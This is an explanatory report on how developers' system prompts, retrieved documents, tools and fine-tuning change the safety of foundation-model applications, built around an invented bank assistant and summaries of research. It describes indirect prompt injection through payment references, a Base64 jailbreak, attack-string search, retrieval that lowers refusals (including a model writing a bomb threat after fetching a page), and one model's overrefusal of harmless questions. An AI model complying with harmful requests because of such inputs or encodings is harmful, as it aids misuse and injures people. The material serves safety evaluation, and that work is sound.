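# Safety risks when developers connect foundation models to new data, tools and deployment settings

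## How an application is built on another company's model

A foundation model is an AI model, trained on broad data, that people can adapt to many tasks. Examples include OpenAI's GPT models, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama. Training one takes more money and computing power than most companies have, so a company that wants AI in its product usually builds on another company's model. It writes instructions for the model, connects it to documents and software, perhaps trains it a little further, and releases the result to its customers or staff.

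The company that trained the model has normally tested its safety before offering it to others, but those tests do not cover the banking assistant or hospital booking system that another company later builds with it. How far the results apply to such applications is an open question, though some researchers argue that only a whole system can be called safe or unsafe. The answer depends on what a developer adds and where each addition goes. Suppose a bank wants a chat assistant for its customers but does not intend to train its own model.

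### Who is involved

The bank gets its model from a model provider, an organisation that trains a foundation model and offers it to others. The bank is a downstream developer because it builds an application on a model someone else trained. "Application" means the whole system a user meets: model, instructions, data, tools, filters and interface. The bank also deploys the application, which is a separate role even when one company fills both. If the bank had bought the assistant ready-made from a software firm, that firm would be the developer, and the bank would be deploying an assistant whose instructions it might never have read. The users are the customers who type into the application.

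*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) defines a downstream developer slightly differently, as an actor that fine-tunes or otherwise modifies another actor's foundation model. This excludes a company that uses a model unchanged, but prompting and tool use count as modifications, so the bank qualifies under either definition. Statutes have their own definitions. The paper's map of the industry also includes cloud companies, data suppliers and the hubs that host models for download, and the paper notes that one company can hold several of these positions at once.

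Control and knowledge are split between these parties. The bank has only partial information about how the provider trained the model. Williams and colleagues note that the provider is unlikely to foresee the risks of every modification that thousands of developers might make.

### What the provider delivers

A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, which are learned numbers, usually billions of them. The provider first sets the weights by training the model to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing. The result, often called a base model, continues any text it is given, harmful or not, because it has not yet been trained to refuse. The provider then trains it further to follow instructions and refuse some requests. The supplied model is the one the provider hands over after this training.

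The term "base model" can mislead because it has more than one meaning. Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, which came out of a 2024 workshop with the code-hosting company GitHub, describes foundation models in general as "large-scale base models". The term can also mean a model with no safety training, so readers need to check which meaning a warning about "base models" uses. The bank's model has had safety training. If its assistant turns out less safe than the provider's tests suggested, the relevant comparison is with the model as supplied.

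The bank can use the model through the provider's API, an interface over which the bank's software sends text and gets text back while the weights stay on the provider's computers. If the provider has released the weights, the bank can instead download them and run the model on machines it chooses.

### How the model receives its input

A language model takes in a single sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step it computes

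$$P_\theta(x_{n+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_n),$$

the probability of every possible next token $x_{n+1}$, given all the tokens so far and the weights $\theta$. Software picks one token, appends it to the sequence and runs the computation again, until the reply is complete. The weights stay the same throughout. For the next message in the conversation, the application typically supplies the earlier messages again along with the new one.

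So a developer can change the model's behavior through the text $x$ or the weights $\theta$. Everything else the bank builds is ordinary software that determines what goes into the text and what happens to the output.

The model receives the bank's rules and the customer's messages in the same sequence. Special markers show where the developer's instructions end and the user's words begin, and providers train their models to give priority to the developer's text. This often works, but the priority is a learned tendency, stored in the same weights as the model's knowledge of grammar and geography, and no separate mechanism inside the model enforces it.

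### The bank builds its assistant

The bank starts by writing a system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before the user's words. The prompt might be a page long and tell the model to answer questions about the bank's accounts and cards, be polite, give no investment advice, and pass complaints to a person. The whole prompt enters the input with every request, but the model's weights do not change. The bank can rewrite the prompt in an afternoon, and customers ordinarily never see it.

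A customer asks why the bank charged her £12 on Tuesday. The supplied model lacks information about this bank's fees, so the bank uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which finds documents relevant to a request and places them in the model's input before it answers. In a common design, software first cuts the policy documents into short passages, and a small separate model turns each passage into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for passages with similar meanings. The software converts the customer's question in the same way, finds the closest passages and adds them to the input. One of them lists a £12 fee for urgent transfers abroad. Again, the supplied model's weights do not change. The bank controls the document store and the search, but it does not choose the passages for each question by hand. An outdated fee schedule left in the store can end up in the input as easily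 as the current one.

The passage explains the fee but not whether this customer made such a transfer. To find that out, the model needs tools. The bank adds each available tool's name, purpose and required details to the input. The model can then produce a tool call, such as `get_transactions(date="2026-10-06")`, which is structured output that makes other software act. The model cannot access the account directly. The bank's software recognises the call, checks permissions, fetches the records and adds them to the sequence, and the model continues from the longer text. A careful bank would take the account number from the customer's login rather than let the model supply it.

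A second tool sends messages, so the assistant can also email the customer an explanation. An agent is a model that can call tools, often over several steps, to complete a task. A connector is the software that links a tool to an outside service, such as a mailbox, file store or code repository. Tools do not change the model's weights, but they increase the harm a mistake can cause, because a wrong output can now send a confidential record to the wrong person.

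Connections to data sources also let outsiders put text into the model's input. In a bank's application, for example, the bank controls the connection to its transaction records, but each record includes a payment reference written by whoever sent the money. Applications that read incoming emails or web pages also take in text written by outsiders. An attacker who hides instructions in such content is attempting indirect prompt injection.

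The bank finds the assistant's tone too stiff, and so it turns to fine-tuning: further training of the supplied model on a smaller, chosen set of data. It collects old chats in which its staff helped customers. Training then adjusts the weights to raise

$$\sum \log P_\theta(\text{staff reply} \mid \text{conversation so far}),$$

that is, to make the replies its staff actually gave more probable. This is the one step in the example that changes $\theta$. The old chats need not appear in the input afterwards, because their influence is in the new weights. Nothing in the formula protects the provider's refusal training, and the bank has to add examples of refusals if it wants the training data to reinforce them. Partnership on AI says that fine-tuning can make a model safer or less safe, depending on intent and implementation. It is cheap, too: drawing on earlier research, Williams and colleagues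 put the typical cost below 1% of the model's original training cost.

Who controls fine-tuning depends on how the model is delivered. If the model is offered through an API, the provider decides whether to allow fine-tuning, can inspect the data, and keeps the altered weights on its servers. A bank that has downloaded the weights can fine-tune the model without the provider.

Last, the bank puts a guardrail filter in front of the model. This is a separate classifier that checks inputs or outputs and blocks those it classifies as unsafe. Meta's Llama Guard, for example, is an openly available model that developers can use as a filter. The filter does not add to the main model's input or change its weights, and the bank decides how strict to make it. A filter that is too strict will turn away customers who mention fraud because they have just been defrauded. A filter that checks only the customer's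 message will miss anything that comes in later through a policy document or a payment reference, and it will not check the model's reply. The bank has to add those checks separately.

### What the provider's safety work covers

Partnership on AI's *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, first published in October 2023, recommends that model providers carry out internal safety evaluations before release, red teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour) and monitoring after release. It also recommends safeguards against unsafe uses and documentation for developers. A given provider may do more or less than this. The guidance covers the model and the provider's own interfaces, and leaves application developers to evaluate the risks of their particular uses.

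In the tests with harmful questions, the usual measure is the refusal rate, the share of requests that the model declines. Attack tests use the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts, or of harmful requests, that produce the unsafe result. The two rates need not add up to 100%, since a model can fail to refuse and still give a useless answer. A high refusal rate is good only if the requests were harmful, and would be a defect on ordinary questions about overdrafts.

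How much of this work the bank keeps depends on where each part sits.

| Provider's safety work | Bank uses the provider's service | Bank runs downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training, stored in the weights | Arrives with the model; fine-tuning can weaken it | Arrives with the model; the bank can alter it without the provider knowing |
| Tests with harmful questions | Bank gets whatever results the provider publishes, for the supplied model | The same |
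| Filters on the provider's servers | Stay in place if the provider runs them on the service the bank has bought | Do not come with the weights; the bank must install its own |
| Monitoring for misuse | Provider can watch traffic and cut off access | Provider sees no traffic; the bank must do its own monitoring |
| Later fixes to the model | Provider can apply them centrally | Bank must obtain and install a new version |

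A filter on a provider's consumer chatbot may not run on its API, so the bank should ask whether it does. The bank could also have a hosting company run openly released weights for it, an arrangement that falls between the two columns. Partnership on AI observes that such a host can monitor use much as an application developer can, but that monitoring may be infeasible once people run a model on their own devices.

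The service looks like the safer choice from the table, but it has drawbacks. A model behind an API can change while the bank is relying on it. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record that members, who come from public bodies and private firms, discussed how little control companies may have over vendors' updates, which often come at short notice. Williams and colleagues also argue that a developer that holds the weights may be better placed to find and fix the risks of its own modifications than one that fine-tuned through an API. The bank would need staff with the skills to do this.

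Even on the provider's service, with every filter running, the published results describe a model without this bank's prompt, documents, tools and customer chats. Some providers test their models as agents, with tools attached, but not with this bank's tools. The direct way to find out whether these additions matter is a matched comparison, which gives the same model the same request in two configurations and compares the results. Researchers might send 100 harmful requests to the supplied model, then send the same requests to that model with the policy documents in its input. If the refusal rate drops from 97% to 80%, and repeated runs give much the same gap, the documents caused the drop.

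### How common such applications are

The bank is invented, but many real firms have taken at least some of the same steps. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) surveyed 628 organisations, including 352 financial firms. Of these firms, 63% used internal workflows built on external foundation models, and 74% were at least piloting AI-powered customer support. A smaller share, 52%, were adopting agents, with 29% at the pilot stage and 23% further along. Supply is concentrated, with 76% of the financial firms using OpenAI's models. Financial-technology companies outnumbered traditional institutions in the sample and were further ahead with agents, so the figures probably overstate adoption at the average high-street bank.

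Outside finance, the use of AI agents varies with an organisation's size. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,719 people by the consultancy McKinsey. Among respondents at organisations with annual revenue above $1 billion, 40% said their organisation was scaling AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations the figure stayed at 22%. McKinsey used a fairly demanding definition of an agent, which required a system that can autonomously plan and execute several steps.

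British figures look higher still. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a joint survey with the Financial Conduct Authority, drew 196 respondents, of whom 105 answered in full. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that 80% of those 105 had deployed agents, mostly to support decisions that humans made and carried out, and only 2% had agents with broad autonomy. Third parties supplied 39% of the AI systems that firms reported and 53% of those they rated highly material. These results describe the firms that took part, not the whole sector.

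Agents that move money are much rarer. *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), by the law firm Lewis Silkin, reports that fewer than 10% of respondents expected agents to approve customer outcomes, execute trades or initiate payments, even counting planned deployments. Firms were more willing to use agents for customer communications, which is roughly as far as the invented bank has gone.

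## The argument that safety belongs to the whole system

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argued that, with a few exceptions, nobody can answer a safety question about a model without knowing the setting in which it will run. On this view, the bank cannot find out whether its provider's model is safe until it specifies what its assistant will do. They thought that most of the field treated safety as a property of the model, and that this assumption survived because it was convenient. If it were true, a company could test a model, release it and know the limits of its liability.

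Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is phishing. A phishing email might tell someone that a project deadline is close and ask them to open an attachment. Only the attachment is malicious, and the model has no access to it. To be sure of never writing a phishing email, a model would have to refuse to write any emails, including legitimate marketing ones. They see the same pattern in biology, where most of what a would-be bioterrorist needs to ask is ordinary laboratory science. They conclude that the main defences against misuse belong outside the model, in tools such as email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses.

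The essay is mostly about misuse. Its authors think the argument also applies to accidents, bias and prompt injection, "though less strongly". They make an exception for output that is harmful however it is used, such as AI-generated child sexual abuse material. They first counted intimate images made without consent as another exception, until a reader pointed out that a model cannot tell whether the person shown has consented. They still think it is a reasonable tradeoff for a model to refuse all requests for nude images, unlike refusing all requests to write emails.

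The bank can write the context into the system prompt, whereas a phisher deliberately hides it from the model. An agent that drafts the email and builds the linked web page also has more context than the essay assumes. The bank worries more about accidents, where the case for looking at the whole system depends more on how its parts combine.

### How parts combine

*AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) uses the word "cascade" for the way each part of an application affects the parts after it. It gives the example of an imaginary workplace chatbot for mental health. An employee types that he is feeling overwhelmed, and software fetches his recent messages about deadlines and late nights. A bought-in classifier predicts a mental health crisis, the prediction triggers an intervention plan, and a language model writes a therapeutic reply to match.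 The employee's passing complaint has become a formal report, even though each part may have worked as designed. A test of the language model alone would find that its reply suits someone in crisis, but would miss that the employee was not in crisis.

Safety science, which studies accidents in complex systems, treats safety in much the same way. According to *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), many accidents happen even when everything in a system works as intended.

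Neumann and Singh describe three obstacles for anyone who audits such a system:

- **Parts that cannot be separated.** An auditor can lift one ingredient out of a salad but not out of a blended soup, an image they borrow from earlier work by Sarah Cen and colleagues. If the soup tastes wrong, the fault may lie in the combination. Researchers have found that a safe model with safe documents can give unsafe answers.
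- **Limited visibility.** Each company typically sees only the parts it manages. Open weights help somewhat, but the software around the model can stay hidden.
- **Changing configurations.** One component's result can decide which component runs next, and an agent may choose its tools as it works. Two requests to the same application can therefore pass through different parts.

Even specialists can have trouble getting a full view of a system. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes an outside review of Google DeepMind's argument that its AI lacked the ability to pursue hidden goals. The reviewers didn't have an adequate description of the whole deployed system, so they had to construct one themselves. Configurations also change, partly because vendors release updates. Aircraft software, by contrast, stays frozen after certification, according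 to *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026).

Neumann and Singh also criticize tests of finished applications, which can show that something went wrong without showing which parts caused it. They want audits of how the parts interact, in addition to model tests. Their argument is conceptual, and they do not measure how often cascades cause harm.

A very small example is enough to prove that separate checks can miss a danger. Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, considers capabilities that are harmless alone and harmful together. In the bank's case, let $u_1$ be the ability to read customer records, $u_2$ the ability to send messages outside the bank, and $f$ a leaked record. Write $\mathrm{cl}(A)$ for everything that a set of capabilities $A$ makes possible. Then

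$$\mathrm{cl}(\{u_1\}) = \{u_1\}, \quad \mathrm{cl}(\{u_2\}) = \{u_2\}, \quad \mathrm{cl}(\{u_1, u_2\}) = \{u_1, u_2, f\}.$$

An inspector who checks the two components separately will pass both. Spera, who works for a company and has a provisional patent on the methods, acknowledges that the mathematics is not new and that security engineers have studied such combinations for decades. They are evidently common, since 42.6% of 900 multi-tool tasks from public benchmarks had a step that needed several capabilities at once, but the count doesn't measure whether they are dangerous. If the bank can list its capabilities and the rules for combining them, software can quickly work out the consequences.

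Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, go further and prove that no algorithm can always tell in advance whether an agent with general computing tools will run a dangerous program. Their proof uses an agent that runs a program $p$ on the user's input and, if $p$ finishes, runs a dangerous program $q$. To predict whether the agent will run $q$, a checker must predict whether $p$ will finish, which no algorithm can do for every program and input. If the agent has fixed limits on time and memory, a checker can decide the question in principle, but the computation can be too large to be practical.

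This proof does not fit the bank's assistant well. Looking up transactions and sending an email are tasks that finish, so the trick with $p$ does not work there. The proof would be more relevant if the bank let the assistant write and run its own code. Even then, the theorem concerns only perfect checkers, and an imperfect one might still catch nearly everything that matters.

### A formula for the risk

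A simple formula shows what changes between the provider's test and the bank's application. Let $c$ be the configuration: the weights, system prompt, documents, tools and filters. Let $D$ be the population of requests, and let $L$ be a harm function, which gives each outcome a number for how bad it is. The risk is the expected harm per request,

$$R(c, D, L) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\big[L(x, y_c(x))\big],$$

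where $x$ is one request drawn from $D$ and $y_c(x)$ is what the model does with it in configuration $c$. In words: draw a request at random, let the model respond, score the harm, and average over many draws.

A provider measures this for one $c$, one $D$ and one $L$. For example, it might run the supplied model on a fixed list of questions and count 1 for each bad answer. The bank's documents then change $c$, its customers change $D$, and a tool that makes payments changes $L$, because a mistake can now move money.

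In an example with invented numbers, the provider finds an error rate of 0.001, and each error costs £1 of staff time to correct. The bank's documents raise the error rate to 0.003, and its customers, who ask harder questions than those in the test, raise it to 0.006. When the bank adds the payment tool, the cost of each error rises to £50.

| Step | Error rate | Harm per error | Expected harm per request | Added by this step |
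|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's test | 0.001 | 1 | 0.001 | – |
| Bank's documents | 0.003 | 1 | 0.003 | 0.002 |
| Bank's customers | 0.006 | 1 | 0.006 | 0.003 |
| Payment tool | 0.006 | 50 | 0.300 | 0.294 |

Expected harm has risen 300-fold, from £1 per thousand requests to £300. A team that measured only the error rate would see a sixfold rise and miss the rest of the increase in harm.

The share of the increase attributed to the payment tool depends on the order of the steps. In the table's order, it is 98%. If the bank adds the tool first, expected harm goes from 0.001 to 0.05, an increase of 0.049. The documents then add 0.1 and the customers 0.15. The tool's share drops to 16%, although the finished application is the same. Neither split is more correct, because the effects multiply ($3 \times 2 \times 50 = 300$).

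The bank would find it more useful to calculate how much undoing each change would lower the risk. Removing the payment tool would lower it by 0.294, removing the documents by 0.2, and returning to the provider's mix of requests by 0.15. These reductions add up to more than twice the total increase, so they cannot be treated as shares of blame, but the bank can use them to decide where to act. The calculation still assumes that each change multiplies the risk by the same factor whatever else is in place. In a real application, the documents might cause problems only for certain customers, and the tool's description, which is also part of the model's input, might change the error rate too.

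### Why an unchanged model might make more errors

In the example, the error rate rises when the developer connects the model to the bank's documents and customers, even though the model's weights do not change. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) offers an explanation for failures of this kind, called mismatched generalisation. Refusal training uses a much narrower range of text than the training that gives a model its general abilities, so the model has abilities that refusal training does not cover. When a request relies on one of these abilities, the model can follow the instruction, but the refusal training may have no effect.

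Their clearest example used Base64, a standard code that turns text into strings of letters and digits. GPT-4 gave unsafe answers to 3% of 32 harmful requests in plain English, but to 34% when they encoded the requests and asked for encoded replies. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly failed to understand the code, and 91% of its replies were too unclear to count either way. GPT-4 was vulnerable because it was capable enough to understand the code. Both models are long out of date, so the percentages are a poor guide to current ones.

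This matters to developers because inputs can differ from the safety training data without being malicious. Wei and colleagues also listed requests for unusual output formats, including JSON, a structured format that software can read and that tool calls commonly use. Providers now train models to make tool calls, which may have narrowed that gap, but the bank cannot directly check how much of its own material the training covered.

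Wei and colleagues doubted that larger models alone would solve the problem, because new abilities give safety training more to cover. They argued for "safety-capability parity", meaning safeguards as sophisticated as the model they protect. This matters to a bank that relies on a small guardrail filter, because the filter may fail to recognise something that the main model understands.

Mismatched generalisation remains a hypothesis. Companies keep their training methods private, so Wei and colleagues had only indirect evidence for it. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still described the causes of such failures as not well enough understood. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports further support for the hypothesis from attacks that combine several techniques. Most of this evidence comes from people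 trying to break models, and Wei and colleagues accept that safety training reduces bad behaviour in normal use.

### When safety would carry over

The formula also shows what would have to be true for a provider's result to apply to the bank. Suppose three limits hold:

- for every request, the bank's configuration raises the average harm by at most a factor $a$, using the provider's own scoring;
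- no request is more than $k$ times as common among the bank's customers as in the provider's test;
- no outcome is more than $m$ times as harmful in the bank's setting as the provider's scoring assumed.

Then

$$R_{\text{bank}} \le a \cdot k \cdot m \cdot R_{\text{provider}}.$$

If all three factors are close to 1, the provider's result applies almost unchanged. That might be roughly the case for a general chat assistant with a short system prompt, no tools and ordinary users. If the factors are 3, 2 and 50, the maximum is 300 times the provider's figure, which the invented bank reached.

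The limit on $k$ is the hardest to defend. If customers send a request the test never included, no finite $k$ exists and the bound fails. Almost every long message is unique, so a tester has to group requests into types and assume the model treats all requests of one type alike. Mismatched generalisation is a reason to doubt that assumption.

A stricter guarantee has the same weakness. *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (2025), which is about AI in machines such as self-driving cars, defines a model as inherently safe if it meets the required safety properties on every input in a dataset. A model that meets this definition could still fail on inputs outside the dataset.

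### The case for making the model safe

Some dangers do come from the model itself, and removing them there can work very well. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch on data filtered to remove text related to dangerous biology. Their stronger filter removed 8% to 9% of the documents, and they observed no loss of unrelated abilities. When they tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning, the models resisted for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after the main training. A bank that fine-tunes such a model on old customer chats is very unlikely to undo that protection by accident.

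Changing the weights did little to weaken the protection, but the filtered models could still use the missing information when a search tool or other source put it into the input. This hardly matters for most businesses, because the documents they supply, such as a bank's policies, contain no virology. The models were small, with 6.9 billion parameters, and the tests used harmless biology questions as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge.

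A provider can also protect thousands of applications at once, and its mistakes can spread just as widely. If better training halves the error rate in every configuration, expected harm per request falls by 0.0005 in the provider's test and by 0.15 in the invented bank's application. The bank's reduction is 300 times as large and requires no action by the bank. The factors that make an application riskier than the test also increase the harm that each improvement to the model prevents.

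Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a provider that runs the model itself can also monitor an account over hundreds of queries, which makes misuse easier to recognise than it would be from a single request. They consider detecting misuse this way a far easier technical problem than building safety into the model.

Cullen O'Keefe (2024) replied to the essay in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, arguing that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or its setting, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. The two sides are closer than their titles suggest, since Narayanan and Kapoor deny that red teaming and alignment work on models are useless. *AI Safety* (2026) also calls for checks at both levels, and notes that a system that has passed its checks can become a component of a larger one, which then needs its own checks. The remaining dispute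 is over where most of the effort should go, a question lawmakers also face when they choose between regulating models and regulating uses.

For a developer choosing between models, the most important claim is that a safer model is usually a better starting point. This can be true even if the provider's error rate is badly wrong for the bank's application, as long as the model that did better in the test also does better in use. It probably does in most cases, but exceptions are easy to construct. Suppose model A has an error rate of 0.001 in the test and model B has 0.002. If the bank's documents and customers multiply A's rate by six and B's by two, A's rate becomes 0.006 and B's 0.004, so a bank that chose A for its test result would have the model that makes more errors in use.

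Only matched comparisons can show the bank how often that happens and whether a given addition raises or lowers the risk. An accurate fee schedule, for example, might make the assistant less likely to mislead a customer than the supplied model would be. Proofs about combined capabilities establish only that a failure is possible, and the formula gives a result for any numbers entered, accurate or not.

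## Experiments that add retrieved documents

In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) tested whether retrieved documents make a model's answers safer. They asked eleven models 5,592 harmful questions, first without documents and then with five paragraphs from English Wikipedia that a keyword search had found for each question. A separate model, Llama Guard 2, classified every answer as safe or unsafe. Nobody had tampered with the paragraphs, so the experiment did not test the risk from documents that an attacker plants.

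Eight of the eleven models gave far more unsafe answers when they had the documents. The share of unsafe answers from Llama-3-8B, a small open model from Meta, rose from 0.3% to 9.2%, and the number of risk categories in which it gave them rose from 7 to all 16. Instructing a model to use only the documents, rather than its own knowledge as well, made almost no difference.

### Where the unsafe answers came from

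Wikipedia has articles about malware and explosives, so the documents are the obvious suspect. To check, An and colleagues had two models label the paragraphs, and counted a set of five as unsafe if both models judged the same paragraph unsafe. By that count 94.7% of the sets were safe. Llama-3-8B gave unsafe answers to 7.9% of the questions that came with a safe set and to 31.5% of those that came with an unsafe one. Together,

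$$0.947 \times 0.079 + 0.053 \times 0.315 = 0.0748 + 0.0167 \approx 0.092,$$

which is the 9.2% again. The first product is the part that followed safe documents, and it makes up 0.0748 of 0.0915, or about 82%. An unsafe set was four times as likely to lead to an unsafe answer, but safe sets were 18 times as common. Removing every unsafe paragraph would have brought the rate down only to about 7.9%.

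The labels are a weak point because a paragraph counted as unsafe only if both models flagged it. But the labels would have to be very wrong to change the conclusion. Unsafe documents could explain the whole rise only if about 28% of the sets were unsafe, assuming the missed sets did as much damage as those the two models caught.

An and colleagues read a sample of these cases and saw two patterns. Sometimes the model put harmless information to a harmful use, such as when it turned a passage about police tracking vehicles by GPS into advice on evading pursuit. In other cases it added harmful details from its own training, even though it had been told to use only the documents.

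The size of the effect varied a great deal between models. The last column here applies the calculation above to each model's figures.

| Model | No documents | Safe documents | Unsafe documents | All questions, with documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% | 1.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% | 9.2% |
| Llama-3-70B | 1.8% | 6.9% | 34.6% | 8.4% |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% | 2.9% |
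| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% | 12.8% |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 20.5% | 35.0% | 73.9% | 37.1% |

An and colleagues concluded that the safest model without documents will probably be the safest with them, and the ranking mostly held, with the Mistral models near the bottom both times. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3-8B both scored 0.3% without documents, and with documents one was about nine times as unsafe as the other. A bank choosing between two models with excellent published scores likewise cannot tell from those scores which will be safer with documents.

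Google's Gemma-7B seemed hardly affected by the retrieved documents. An and colleagues then asked the models 445 harmless questions whose answers were in the retrieved paragraphs. Gemma refused 22.2% of them and got only 42.5% right, while every other model refused fewer than 5% and got at least 63% right. Gemma often replied that the documents contained nothing relevant when they did. Its low rate of unsafe answers was partly due to this failure to find relevant information, which a test with only harmful questions would not have revealed.

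Attack tests can mislead in a similar way. An and colleagues used two programs that search for text strings that make a model comply with a harmful question when added to it. Strings tuned on Llama-3-8B without documents worked well in that setting, but most failed once documents were in the input. Tuning the strings with documents made them more effective, although adding a string to the question also changed which documents were retrieved. So a bank that tests its assistant with known attack strings could be reassured when the assistant resists them, even if it gives more unsafe answers to plain harmful questions than it did without documents.

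### Agents that run their own searches

In that experiment, software rather than the model chose the documents. In *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) built agents that decide whether to search, then write their own queries and summarise the results, using either Wikipedia or the open web. The researchers tested five small models. The table gives refusal rates on SafeArena, a set of 250 harmful tasks such as spreading misinformation or committing cybercrime. The margins of error are roughly 6 to 12 percentage points either way.

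| Model | No retrieval | Wikipedia agent | Wikipedia agent with safety prompt | Web agent | Web agent with safety prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 90% | 62% | 68% | 72% | 82% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 82% | 65% | 75% | 61% | 82% |
| Gemma 3-4B | 88% | 63% | 79% | 57% | 78% |
| Mistral-7B | 86% | 57% | 70% | 47% | 67% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 75% | 68% | 70% | 63% | 68% |

The safety prompt told the agent to consider ethical, legal and safety concerns before writing a query, and to check its answer afterwards. It partly reversed the drop in refusals, although Yu and colleagues list the failure of such prompts among their main findings. Across the five models, three agents and four test sets, retrieval lowered the refusal rate by 22 points on average, and the prompt recovered 10 of them. The prompt raised refusals in 50 of the 60 combinations, and Llama's web agent recovered all of its lost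 refusals.

The prompt did not always help. On XSTest, a set of 200 unsafe requests, adding it lowered GPT-4o-mini's refusal rate with Wikipedia from 85% to 76%. The prompt is still worth including because it is only a few sentences long and can undo nearly half the loss.

Yu and colleagues write that agents with retrieval often behave less safely than "uncensored" models without it, meaning copies with their refusal mechanism deliberately disabled. This claim needs care. The disabling did not always work, and the uncensored Mistral still refused 93% of questions on one test of social bias. On the two sets of harmful requests, every Wikipedia and web agent refused at least as often as the uncensored copy of its own model.

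Another agent used Llama 3.2-3B and searched for passages with similar meanings, which makes it the closest to the invented bank's design. With this search, its refusals on SafeArena fell from 82% to 36%, below the 54% of the model's uncensored copy.

A model that refuses less often also doesn't necessarily give harmful answers. On XSTest, Llama's refusal rate fell from 98% to between 86% and 88%, depending on the agent, but its average safety score, on a scale of 1 to 5, fell only from 4.96 to between 4.81 and 4.88. Many of the requests it stopped refusing must have received fairly harmless answers.

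Retrieval reduced refusals less in larger models. Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters refused 82% of the SafeArena tasks without retrieval and 24% with retrieval from Wikipedia. The 27-billion-parameter version refused 91% and 70%, respectively. As Yu and colleagues stress, the gap persists at every size, but it shrank from 58 percentage points in the smaller model to 21 in the larger one.

### Pages that warn against the harm

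An agent's search, its choice of page and the page's content all change together, so it is hard to tell which of them lowers refusals. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, took the search away and fixed the page. They paired 320 harmful requests with 1,405 real web pages and tested eight open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. GPT-4o scored each reply from 1, a refusal, to 5, full compliance. Human raters broadly agreed with its scores on a sample of 400 replies. There were four conditions:

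1. The model gets the harmful request alone. Mean harmfulness was 1.80.
2. The text of the page is in the prompt, followed by the request. The mean rose to 2.47.
3. One message gives the page's address and the request. The model acts as an agent, fetching the page with a tool and then answering. This had the highest mean, 2.66.
4. The first message asks the model only to fetch the page, and the harmful request comes in a second message. The mean was 2.44.

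Putting the text in the prompt accounted for 0.67 points of the 0.86-point rise. Fetching the page in response to the harmful request added the other 0.19, but this extra harm disappeared if the model fetched the page before it saw the request. Nawal and colleagues suggest that a model becomes less likely to refuse a request after acting on it by fetching something, an effect they call commitment bias.

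The researchers also sorted the pages by how far each supported or opposed the harmful request. Agents had a mean score of 2.91 with pages that directly enabled the harm. Even pages that warned or argued against it raised the mean to 2.25, from 1.80 without any page. This increase appeared in seven of the eight models and was statistically reliable in five.

In one case, Qwen2.5-14B refused to write a bomb threat, but wrote a detailed one after fetching a page for fire wardens about evacuation and incident reporting. The bank's own documents could have the same effect. If a customer asks how to launder money, the most relevant document in the store is probably the bank's policy against money laundering.

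Warning pages usually had a much smaller effect on closed models than on open ones, where it averaged +0.45. The effect was +0.07 for both Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o4-mini and +0.09 for GPT-4, all of which refused nearly everything to begin with. It was larger for DeepSeek-V3 (+0.22) and two Gemini models (+0.39 and +0.61), so the effect is not always small for commercial products.

The closed-model averages leave out requests for copyrighted text, on which the warning pages made four of the six models much safer, by 1.75 to 3.38 points. Nawal and colleagues excluded these requests because the pages are about enforcement, not the work the user wants, and so are barely relevant. That is a fair reason, but copyright makes up a quarter of the benchmark, and including it at that weight would cancel or reverse the average effect for all four models.

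### Does the content of the pages matter?

Yu and colleagues concluded that the loss of safety depends little on what the agent retrieves. With Llama 3.2-3B, retrieving a single document caused most of the drop in refusals. Retrieving ten documents at each of four steps lowered refusals only a little further, and a search that found nearly three times as many of the right documents did not restore refusals.

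When Nawal and colleagues used off-topic pages instead, the agents' mean harmfulness fell from 2.66 to 1.72, slightly below the figure with no page. In a second analysis, the average over three off-topic subjects was 1.80. The off-topic pages covered malware for cash machines, the drug MDMA and a security flaw in Linux, but they did not make the models more willing to help with other kinds of harm.

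Both findings can be right. Yu and colleagues varied how much the agents found and how accurately they searched, but the agents were presumably always looking for something related to the request. The researchers didn't test the effect of unrelated pages.

*RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) tested five open models on 346 harmful questions with no documents, with a Wikipedia article containing the answer, with articles on the same topic but without the answer, or with random articles. All five models gave harmful responses most often when they had the article containing the answer. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, correctly answered 6.4% of the harmful questions without documents and 41.3% with that article.

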